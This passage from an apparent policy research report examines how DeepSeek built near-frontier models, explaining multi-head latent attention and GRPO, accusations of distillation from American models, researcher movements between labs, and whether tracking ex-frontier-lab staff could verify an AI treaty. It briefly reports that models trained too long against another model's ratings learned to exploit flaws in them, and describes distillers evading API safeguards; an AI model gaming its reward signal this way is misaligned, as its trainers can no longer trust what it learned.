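DeepSeek's recruits arrived with research training, mostly from leading Chinese universities. Students no longer need to go abroad for such training. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference found that 41 per cent of its sample worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). A doctoral student in Beijing could therefore learn current methods from a supervisor and other students. But that student would seldom have had thousands of chips to practise on, so university research explains DeepSeek's ideas better than it explains the company's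 ability to run large training jobs.

Some of the team's know-how probably also came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. At least three core contributors to R1 had trained with Microsoft as students, and DeepSeek credits all three with important work in the contributions list of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Daya Guo and Peiyi Wang showed that rewarding a model only for correct final answers leads it to produce long chains of reasoning. Zhibin Gou proposed a change to the reinforcement learning method, and Zhihong Shao helped show that the change mattered. Shao and Gou had worked on mathematical problem-solving at Microsoft, so they brought relevant experience.

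The former Microsoft interns can't have brought the whole method for R1 with them, because nobody had published one during their 2023 internships. Two other people credited with major contributions, Wang and Junxiao Song, have no known connection to Microsoft. Microsoft seems to have given a few young researchers a good start on a problem that they and their colleagues solved at DeepSeek.

### Multi-head latent attention

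DeepSeek's best-documented case of learning by doing is multi-head latent attention (MLA), the attention mechanism introduced in V2. It solves a memory problem that arises when a model generates its answer.

Attention consists of many units, called heads, that work in parallel. For every token, each head calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the software multiplies the latest token's query by each earlier token's key to score its relevance. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores.

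The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token. In a long conversation it can take up so much memory that the chip can serve only a few users at once.

In standard attention, a model with *n* heads and *d* numbers per key stores 2 × *n* × *d* numbers per token in each layer. V2 has 128 heads with 128 numbers each, so standard attention would have stored 32,768. Researchers had already tried letting several heads share the same keys and values. That saves memory, but Wang and Kantarcioglu note that the resulting models perform worse than those with standard attention.

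MLA keeps separate keys and values for every head but stores them in compressed form:

1. The model multiplies its internal representation of the token, *h*, by a matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, *c* = *W*ᴰ*h*. In V2, *h* has 5,120 numbers and *c* has 512.
2. The software stores only *c*.
3. Two other matrices turn *c* back into keys and values for all the heads: *k* = *W*ᴷ*c* and *v* = *W*ⱽ*c*.

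Training adjusts all these matrices together, so the model learns a compression that keeps what it needs.

Rebuilding every key for every new token would be slow, so the software avoids it. The relevance score is the dot product of the query *q* and the rebuilt key *W*ᴷ*c*. The software gets the same score by multiplying *q* by the transpose of *W*ᴷ and then taking the dot product of the result with *c*. This takes one matrix multiplication per new token instead of one for every earlier token.

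This shortcut conflicts with rotary position embedding, which rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. The rotation comes between the two steps that the shortcut combines. DeepSeek therefore took position out of the compressed part and added a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, that carries only the position. The model adds the score from this key to the score from the compressed part. V2 therefore stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer, or 1.8 per cent of what standard attention would need with the same heads. The saving is smaller in models with fewer heads, which may be why ChinaTalk's article gives a range of 5 to 13 per cent.

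DeepSeek's own headline figure is that V2's cache is 93.3 per cent smaller than that of DeepSeek 67B. MLA accounts for most of this reduction, but not all of it:

| | DeepSeek 67B | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored per token in each layer | 2,048 | 576 |
| Layers | 95 | 60 |
| Numbers stored per token in total | 194,560 | 34,560 |
| Bits per number | 16 | about 6 |
| Cache per token | 389 kilobytes | 26 kilobytes |

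DeepSeek 67B already shared keys and values between heads, so it used memory fairly efficiently. MLA and having fewer layers cut V2's cache by 82 per cent compared with the older model. The rest of the saving came from storing each number less precisely. With 40 gigabytes of free memory, a server could hold about 25 conversations of 4,000 tokens with DeepSeek 67B and about 385 with V2.

This history fits Liang's account, in which a young researcher had the idea and a team spent months getting it to work. A well-read graduate could have thought of compressing the cache, because the earlier attempts to shrink it had all been published. Getting the compression to work with position encoding without making the model worse required experiments, chips and colleagues.

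Some of what the team learned may still be unpublished. DeepSeek reported that MLA performed better than standard attention, which Wang and Kantarcioglu find surprising because compression loses information. They suspect the separate position key is responsible, but DeepSeek has published no experiment that tests this, and its engineers may or may not have checked.

Others used the method despite the gap in the published record. In February 2025, nine months after V2, *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) presented a way to add MLA to other developers' existing models. In November 2026, *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) described how to shrink the same cache further with 4-bit numbers. Outsiders have also improved other DeepSeek methods. DualPipe, the company's schedule for dividing V3's training between chips, keeps two copies of the model's parameters. Wang and Kantarcioglu cite later work showing that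 the part of the design that needs the second copy is unnecessary.

### GRPO, the method behind R1

DeepSeek also started small when learning to build a reasoning model. In early 2024 it introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model with only 7 billion parameters. A year later it used the method to train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Song with proposing GRPO and writing the first version, and Wang and Runxin Xu with refining it.

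In reinforcement learning, a reward for a good answer means little without a standard of comparison, because a correct answer to an easy question isn't much of an achievement. PPO, the usual method, gets this standard from a separate value model, which predicts the reward an answer will earn. The value model is often about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory. Predicting the reward is also hard, since a reasoning model may write a page of text and then revise its answer.

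GRPO does without the value model. The model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer with the average of the group. If the answers earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the score of answer *i*, called its advantage, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all the rewards) / standard deviation of all the rewards.

Suppose the model gives four answers to an arithmetic question, and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. The software then changes the parameters to make the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

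If three of the four answers are correct, each correct one gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. So the method gives the most credit for rare successes and the largest penalty for rare mistakes. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. The team therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

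DeepSeek first tried the method at full scale on R1-Zero, an experimental model built on V3. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program checked them, giving 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

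DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its default value, but almost as well once the team had tuned it carefully. GRPO's advantage was therefore mostly that it needed less computing power and less tuning. An engineer who had used PPO for years might have known which value to choose, but GRPO made that knowledge unnecessary. A simpler method can replace some tacit knowledge, and anyone could use GRPO once DeepSeek had published it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) now explains it alongside PPO.

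GRPO still required some judgement. The software limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token. Users of PPO commonly set this limit at 0.2, but DeepSeek followed Gou's proposal and used 10 in the first stage of R1's training. DeepSeek explains that too low a limit would stop many tokens from contributing to learning, while too high a limit could make training unstable. It also found that models trained for too long against another model's ratings learned to exploit flaws in those ratings, so it used such ratings in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage.

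The version of the R1 paper that DeepSeek released with the model in January 2025 gave few of these details. DeepSeek included them in a longer version some months later, and until then other teams had to find suitable settings themselves. Several did, at least on small models, which suggests that this kind of tacit knowledge delays a capable imitator by months rather than years.

### The distillation dispute

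American AI companies instead attribute DeepSeek's progress to training its models on the outputs of theirs. This technique, called distillation, is common and legitimate when a company uses its own models, as DeepSeek did with R1 and V3. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to train competing ones, so doing this breaches a contract, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explained to a US Senate committee (Toner (2026)).

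The accusations have become more detailed. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly from DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After R1 came out, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making ongoing efforts to "free-ride" on American labs.

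Later that month Anthropic published the first detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax. DeepSeek's share was just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent. The requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

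Anthropic said the accounts had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and that it used technical data from the requests to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. These claims are specific enough to take seriously, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and used the episode to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

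The US government then made the same charge. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and a State Department cable reported by TechRadar named DeepSeek. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies concluded that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

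Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek also rose sharply. In September, Anthropic reported more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July 2026, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's latest public accusation, on 30 September, was against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February 2026, according to Liu, but it had partly answered them in the R1 paper, which *Nature* published after peer review in September 2025. In the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It admits that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, but says it did not deliberately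 add any such text in the last phase of pre-training. DeepSeek also told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI models' reasoning examples.

DeepSeek's statement about web pages and e-books covers only pre-training, but distilled examples are most useful in post-training. DeepSeek says it made about 600,000 reasoning examples for post-training by having its own model answer questions and keeping the correct answers. Another 200,000 examples covered subjects such as writing and translation. DeepSeek took many of these from the data it had used for V3, and the R1 paper gives less detail on where they came from.

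Other evidence supports DeepSeek's account of R1's reasoning. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it in full. Other groups have used similar reinforcement learning to improve their own models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 had used no OpenAI examples. But he thought these replications showed that the method could work without them.

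### What distillation could supply

DeepSeek tested distillation by training two copies of an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, one with reinforcement learning and the other on R1's outputs. On the same mathematics exam, the first scored 47 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. For a weak model, training on a strong model's outputs can therefore work much better than reinforcement learning.

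DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 805,000 examples, which helps put Anthropic's numbers in context. If every exchange had produced a usable example, the 150,000 from the February report would have filled less than a fifth of that set, and the 12.1 million from July would have filled it 15 times over. At R1's average of about 5,400 tokens per example, the July exchanges would contain 65 billion tokens. That is a very large amount for post-training, but only 0.2 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro.

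Distillation on the July scale could therefore improve a model's reasoning, programming and use of tools a lot. It could also save human work, since a strong model can grade answers that no simple program can check. It can't provide chips, software to run them or a trained base model, and a model's answers don't reveal its architecture. It passes ability from one model to another without teaching the staff very much, although engineers can ask a chatbot for advice about their code.

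The dates also limit how much distillation can explain. The September advisory covers activity since at least late 2024. By then DeepSeek had published V2, MLA and GRPO. Anthropic's July figures come after the V4 preview, so they can't account for it, though they might help explain V4.1-Flash. The February report gives no dates for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. Distillation probably contributed to DeepSeek's recent models, but no published evidence supports the agencies' claim that it was the core of the company's strategy. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in Chinese AI as a whole.

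### What would survive if labs stopped publishing?

Published work probably mattered most to DeepSeek in 2023, when it was copying Llama. DeepSeek's own experiments became more important from V2 onwards. Both depended on university training, since a graduate who can't read the literature critically learns little from papers or from running experiments on chips. Distillation may have become a major help by 2026, but its contribution is the hardest to estimate.

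More secrecy at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would hinder an imitator only slightly, because these companies already keep their most valuable methods to themselves. OpenAI never published the recipe for o1, and DeepSeek produced a comparable model four months after the preview. An imitator would be hindered more if companies such as Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek stopped releasing models. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not become a closed company, since it loses nothing by publishing and gains respect.

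A treaty could go further and ban publication of new methods and models. A team that started after the ban could still use V3, R1 and V4 and the papers on them, because copies are already on thousands of hard drives. These would lose value only as the frontier advanced, and a treaty that worked would slow that advance. The ban would therefore do more to stop a secret project from keeping up with new discoveries than to stop it from reaching the level of 2026 models.

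Chinese universities could keep teaching the published methods, but their students would learn about new ones more slowly. Internships at foreign companies' laboratories might end. That would remove the only known way that frontier-lab experience reached R1's core team, though most of the team seems to have managed without such experience.

The team could keep learning by doing as long as it had chips. It wouldn't always need many, since DeepSeek developed GRPO on a small model. But training R1-Zero required millions of long answers from a very large model, and the team can only find out whether a new design works at full size by running it at full size. Limits on computing power would therefore restrict this kind of learning much more than limits on publication would.

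Distillation is the easiest to restrict, at least for new models. In October 2026, Anthropic gave an early estimate that its latest safeguards had reduced the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes how distillers can get around such controls by buying other people's conversations with the models. Distilling an open-weight model that has already been downloaded requires no account, so a secret project could use V4 as its teacher indefinitely, though it would need other methods to get far beyond V4's level.

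Strict secrecy would also make individuals more important. If nobody could publish a new training method, it would exist only in private files and in the memories of the people who had worked on it. A rival would have to steal it, rediscover it or hire one of those people.

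## Do other leading AI labs depend on people from frontier labs?

Frontier-lab alumni founded Anthropic, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, and all three came near the frontier. Five Chinese developers whose staff had more mixed backgrounds also came near it: Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen team and ByteDance's Seed team.

For each lab, the table lists the first model that its developer claimed matched a closed model less than a year old on at least some standard tests. This measure is generous because developers choose which results to publish, and a stricter one could move some dates by a year. The last column excludes interns and people who joined after that model.

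| Lab | Earlier employers of founders and technical leaders | First near-frontier model | Would alumni-based tracking have pointed to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Claude 2 (2023) | Yes |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind, Meta | Mistral Large 2 (2024) | Yes |
| xAI | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Grok-2 (2024) | Yes |
| Moonshot | Meta, Tencent, Megvii (image recognition), possibly Google | Kimi k1.5 (2025) | Yes in the wider sense, possibly in the strict sense |
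| ByteDance's Seed | Baidu, Microsoft Research Asia | Doubao-1.5-pro (2025) | Only in the wider sense |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Alibaba, Microsoft | QwQ-32B-Preview (2024) | Doubtful, and only in the wider sense |
| Zhipu | Tsinghua University | GLM-4-Plus (2024) | No |
| MiniMax | SenseTime (image recognition) | MiniMax-01 (2025) | No |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer | V3 (2024) | No |

Anthropic, Mistral and xAI all started with people from established AI labs. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021. Arthur Mensch came to Mistral from Google DeepMind, and his co-founders Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Elon Musk hired most of xAI's founding team from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. All three companies advertised these backgrounds, so identifying these people didn't require a tracking system.

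Whether Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, counts as coming from a frontier lab depends on whether internships are included. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The Wire China (2025) reports that he later "worked at Google and Meta", but Caixin Global (2026) describes both jobs as internships, and NDTV dates his time at Google to the end of his doctorate. A list of former employees that excluded interns would therefore have left him out.

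It would have included one of his co-founders, Wu Yuxin, who worked at Meta's research laboratory and created Detectron2, a widely used program for finding objects in images (Tech Buzz China, 2026). LabIndex's *Moonshot AI* also lists Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind, among Wu's former employers. Another co-founder, Zhou Xinyu, had worked at Hulu, Tencent and Megvii (Tech Buzz China, *ZHOU Xinyu (周昕宇)*, 2026), none of which is a frontier lab.

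Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen until March 2026, had joined the company from Peking University. Zhou Jingren, the technology chief of Alibaba's cloud business, had worked at Microsoft, but on data systems and long before ChatGPT was released. ByteDance had a closer link to Microsoft because Ma Wei-Ying and Li Hang, who led research at the company's older AI Lab, had both worked at Microsoft Research Asia.

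### Chinese training grounds

Some Chinese founders without frontier-lab experience had worked on very large models in China before ChatGPT existed. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu, led Wu Dao, a large-model project at the Beijing Academy of AI that produced its main results in 2021. Yang had studied in Tang's laboratory and took part in Wu Dao. According to Caixin Global, Yang's first company, Recurrent AI, worked with Huawei in 2021 on a Chinese language model with about 100 billion parameters.

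MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had been a vice-president at SenseTime, where engineers trained image-recognition models on large clusters. Like High-Flyer's engineers, he came from an organisation that had plenty of chips but wasn't a frontier lab.

Frontier-lab experience may still save time. Four of the nine labs started within a few months of each other in spring 2023, so they are fairly easy to compare. By the measure in the table, Mistral came near the frontier after about 15 months, xAI after 17, DeepSeek after 19 and Moonshot after 22. The two labs founded by frontier-lab alumni were first, but they led DeepSeek by only a few months, and choosing slightly different models could reverse the order. DeepSeek's 19 months also exclude its years of preparation at High-Flyer.

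### How much can nine labs show?

Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek all appear to have come near the frontier without former frontier-lab employees. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that a developer *must* have them. The leaders' careers are public, but those of most junior staff aren't, so the evidence is better for the founders than for the whole workforce.

Nine labs are too few to estimate how often alumni-based tracking would fail. A list limited to former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have missed five of the nine, or six if Wu never worked at Google. Even if these labs were a random sample, five misses out of nine would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent.

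The nine labs aren't a random sample either, because all of them succeeded publicly. An inspector would want to know how many groups with frontier-lab alumni never built a strong model, and how many groups without alumni tried and failed. People from frontier labs have founded many other companies. *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다*, a Korean article in OhmyNews, lists Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. An inspector following alumni would have had to investigate all of these companies, whatever they went on to build.

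The labs also learned from one another, so they don't count as nine separate tests. According to The Wire China, Moonshot's engineers say that K2, the model they released in July 2025, relied heavily on DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had failed, or had kept its methods secret, Moonshot might have taken longer to build K2.

Every lab in the table without former frontier-lab employees was catching up with other labs. Experience at a frontier lab could matter more for staying ahead, since a leader can't copy a method that nobody has published. The American labs have also had many more chips than the Chinese ones, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of their lead comes from people.

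### Chinese companies hire from American labs

China's richest technology companies have been recruiting people with frontier-lab experience, which raises the question of whether that experience is necessary after all. In February 2025, ByteDance made Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of Google DeepMind, its head of foundational research for Seed. According to TechNode (2025), he would report directly to the chief executive and oversee algorithm design and infrastructure.

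Tencent then hired from OpenAI. In September 2025, KrASIA's *OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu joins Tencent* reported that the company had hired Yao, a specialist in AI agents. On 17 December, Tencent announced his position as chief AI scientist and head of two new departments, one for AI infrastructure and one for large language models, according to Caixin Global (2026).

Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined Tencent in July 2026. *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (Zheng, 2026) said he would work on models that handle both images and text. By September he headed multimodal models and reported to Yao, according to TechNode (2026).

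Tracking these moves takes some care with names. Another researcher called Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025. Both men studied at Tsinghua, and their names differ by one Chinese character but are spelled the same in Latin letters.

### Is the experience necessary, useful or prestigious?

ByteDance seems to have got near the frontier without Wu. It released Doubao-1.5-pro in January 2025, the month before reports of his arrival, and claimed that the model beat OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics exam. Wu may well have helped with later models, but OhmyNews credits much of the training system behind one of them, Seed 2.0, to a team that Gu Quanquan set up in early 2025. Gu joined from the University of California, Los Angeles, where he was a professor, and the article mentions no frontier lab in his career.

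The jobs that ByteDance and Tencent gave Wu and Yao suggest that the companies expected practical help. ByteDance moved several technical leaders under Wu, and Tencent put Yao in charge of the departments that build its models. If the companies had only wanted Wu and Yao for their famous names, they could have made them advisers. Someone who has seen which experiments failed at OpenAI could save Tencent months of work, even if Tencent's own staff would have reached the same conclusions eventually.

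Yao can't have brought many years of experience, though. *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (Yu, 2026) reports that he was born in 1998 and joined OpenAI in 2024. He had left by September 2025. Tencent may have valued his ability more than anything he learned at OpenAI. OpenAI chooses its researchers carefully, so other employers can treat a job there as evidence of ability. This makes it hard to separate the effect of working at OpenAI from the effect of being selected by it.

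Prestige also helps with recruiting, because a well-known researcher can attract others. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* reports that Yao recruited Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first language model, to Tencent. But Chinese companies also compete for people who made their names at a Chinese company. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all approached Guo Daya, a core contributor to R1, when he left DeepSeek, and Alibaba offered to put him in charge of post-training. The Chinese business outlet LatePost reported this, as relayed by the Hong Kong news service ET Net.

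LatePost also reported that Guo's total pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan (US$14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*). Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Chinese video business Douyin, denied that Guo had joined on a salary of nearly that much and said all Seed's technical staff had the same pay structure (Yicai, 2026). But he didn't rule out that some of them could earn several hundred million yuan over four years if the business did very well. Guo's pay could therefore still be very large, which suggests that having helped to build R1 could be worth as much to an employer as having worked at OpenAI.

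American companies do much the same. Meta hired Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on the original ChatGPT, from OpenAI in June 2025 and made him chief scientist of its superintelligence group the next month, according to Fortune (2025). Meta already had many experienced AI researchers, but it evidently thought that people from the current leader would help it catch up.

American companies also recruit from Chinese labs. Nathan Chen, aged 17, spent less than a year at Moonshot, where he helped develop techniques that made its Kimi models cheaper to run or train. The Korea Times' *Chinese teen AI prodigy Nathan Chen said to be joining US start-up* (2026) reports that he was moving to Discovery Loop, a company founded by Jeff Dean and three other former senior Google researchers, though neither Chen nor the company had confirmed it. His success at Moonshot is further evidence that people can do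 useful research without long experience, at least within a team that already knows how to train large models.

Frontier-lab experience therefore seems useful and prestigious but not necessary. It's impossible to say how useful it is, because companies usually buy more chips and reorganise their teams when they hire famous researchers. Tencent is worth following because it gave former OpenAI researchers so much authority, but any improvement there could also have other causes.

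### Who has left DeepSeek?

At least five core researchers have left DeepSeek since the second half of 2025, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* names Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the driverless-car company DeepRoute.ai as their destinations. The best-known departures are these:

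| Researcher | Work at DeepSeek | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | V2 | Head of Xiaomi's MiMo models, November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | First language model | Tencent's Hunyuan team, late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | Models that handle images and text | Chief scientist at DeepRoute.ai, January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | R1 and programming models | One of the leaders of agent research at ByteDance's Seed, April 2026 |
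| Wei Haoran | Models that read text in images | Not confirmed; left around February 2026 |

Luo, Wang, Ruan and Guo are the only members of the 31-person Key Team known to have left in nearly two years, a low rate for an industry in which competitors offer large rewards.

Luo's career is the most useful for judging whether DeepSeek alumni can lead an inspector to a new capable lab. She took a master's degree at Peking University, worked on language models at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and joined the fund High-Flyer in 2022, according to VietTimes' *“Thiên tài AI” 9X La Phúc Lỵ*. She is one of the few researchers known to have moved from High-Flyer to DeepSeek. Chinese media reported that Xiaomi, better known for phones and cars, offered her about 10 million yuan a year. She reached Xiaomi's highest job grade within ten months of officially joining.

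Xiaomi's models improved quickly in that time. The Standard's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.5 Pro model under MIT license, topping benchmarks* reports that Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5-Pro in April 2026 and claimed it beat DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several tests. The model has 42 billion active parameters, and Xiaomi trained it on 27 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 70 per cent of the computing used in V4-Pro's main training run. In September, Xiaomi reported that the model's successor, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, led open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 46.3 points to 45 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

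An inspector who noticed Luo's move in November 2025 would therefore have had about five months' warning before Xiaomi claimed to have overtaken DeepSeek, and about ten months' warning before Xiaomi led the open-weight ranking. But Xiaomi had already published a small MiMo model in April 2025, so her appointment was a sign that an existing project had become more serious.

It's also hard to say how much of the improvement came from her. She told a podcast that she had a team of 100, and Xiaomi had plenty of money. MiMo-V2.5-Pro uses a mixture of experts, predicts several tokens ahead and does some of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek had used all these methods in V3 and described them in its papers, so Xiaomi could have adopted them without hiring anyone.

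Luo also attributed the team's speed to its use of AI agents. She set a target of at least 100 exchanges a day per person with an agent, and said the team then did about 40 weeks' worth of research in three or four weeks. That would be at least a tenfold increase in productivity, though she is the only source for it. Even a much smaller gain would let a project use fewer researchers, so there would be fewer careers to track.

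### Are DeepSeek alumni a sign of new labs?

So far Luo is the only good example. Tencent and ByteDance already had large, well-known AI projects when Wang and Guo joined them, and DeepRoute.ai makes driverless-car systems. Tracking these four people would have identified only one rising developer of general models.

Hardly any DeepSeek researchers have started companies. 凤凰网科技 carried a report in November 2026 that most who leave join other companies or return to universities. The report suggests that DeepSeek's flat organisation produces few managers of the kind investors like to back. DeepSeek has also given stock options to important and long-serving employees, and its second funding round valued the company at more than 500 billion yuan. Reports of departures have been rare since the first round. Liang told investors earlier in 2026 that keeping the team stable was a core interest he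 could not compromise on, so those investors have little reason to tempt his staff away.

More people have left other Chinese developers to start companies. Lin Junyang left Qwen and started an AI company in Shanghai. Huang Wenhao, who led model evaluation at ByteDance's Seed, and Zeng Xinxun, who led AI search at Moonshot, also left to start companies. Han Hu, the former Microsoft researcher who had advised some of DeepSeek's staff during their studies, joined Tencent and then founded a company working on AI for robots.

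Some inspectors might add former employees of DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors to their lists. That would have alerted them to Luo's move to Xiaomi, which they would have missed by tracking only people from American labs. But it would not have alerted them to Moonshot's work on K2, because Moonshot could learn from DeepSeek's published model without recruiting the people who made it.

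## Does the DeepSeek case defeat the tracking of former frontier-lab staff?

The DeepSeek case shows that an inspector can't rule out a secret AI project in a country just because every former employee of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has an innocent job. Tracking them could still help, because a single former employee in an unexpected place could reveal a project. None of the main verification proposals relies on former employees alone.

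### What the proposals say

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft treaty that comes closest to tracking former frontier-lab staff, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until somebody knows how to do it safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The coalition would also monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

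DeepSeek's models would have broken these limits. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and V4-Pro about 10²⁵. A project could therefore be eight months behind the American frontier and still violate this treaty.

The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who have worked on banned topics or now work on closely related ones, and monitor where they work. They could also station auditors in organisations where banned research would be hard to tell from legal research. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for monitoring jobs. Governments set it up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

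The draft selects people by the subject they worked on, regardless of employer, so it would cover an engineer who trained V3 at DeepSeek as well as one who trained GPT-5 at OpenAI. Scher and colleagues included DeepSeek's staff when they estimated how many people this involves. They added up the contributor lists of six models and got 2,708 names, a fifth of them from DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's K2. They then raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for anyone to count their contributors.

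They put the number of people critical to frontier development in the hundreds, but their evidence is thin. They cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Probably none of DeepSeek's graduates would have been among them in 2023. For the wider field, they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

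Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that could help enforce a research ban, from rewards for whistleblowers to automated review of a company's code. None of them depends on who used to work at a frontier lab. Scher treats researchers as high-risk if they have the relevant expertise or do similar work legally, and names DeepSeek alongside OpenAI as an organisation that inspectors would already know about. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find undeclared projects.

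*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes six layers of verification. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. OpenAI credited 287 people on GPT-4. If each member of a secret team that size independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94 per cent. For a team of 150, the reported size of DeepSeek's core team in early 2025, it would be 78 per cent.

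This calculation doesn't depend on where the staff worked before. The 1 per cent rate is only an illustration, though, and the real rate could be much lower in a country where talking to foreign officials is dangerous. Baker and colleagues also warn that a violator could rely on a small group of carefully vetted people. With 15 people, the chance falls to 14 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready within a year, whereas many technical methods need years of development. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues would still rely mainly on hardware to check compliance with rules on AI development. They see people-based methods as a possible supplement, because questioning staff puts far more secrets at risk than using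 a device that reports only on what the chips are doing.

### How likely is a team to include a former employee?

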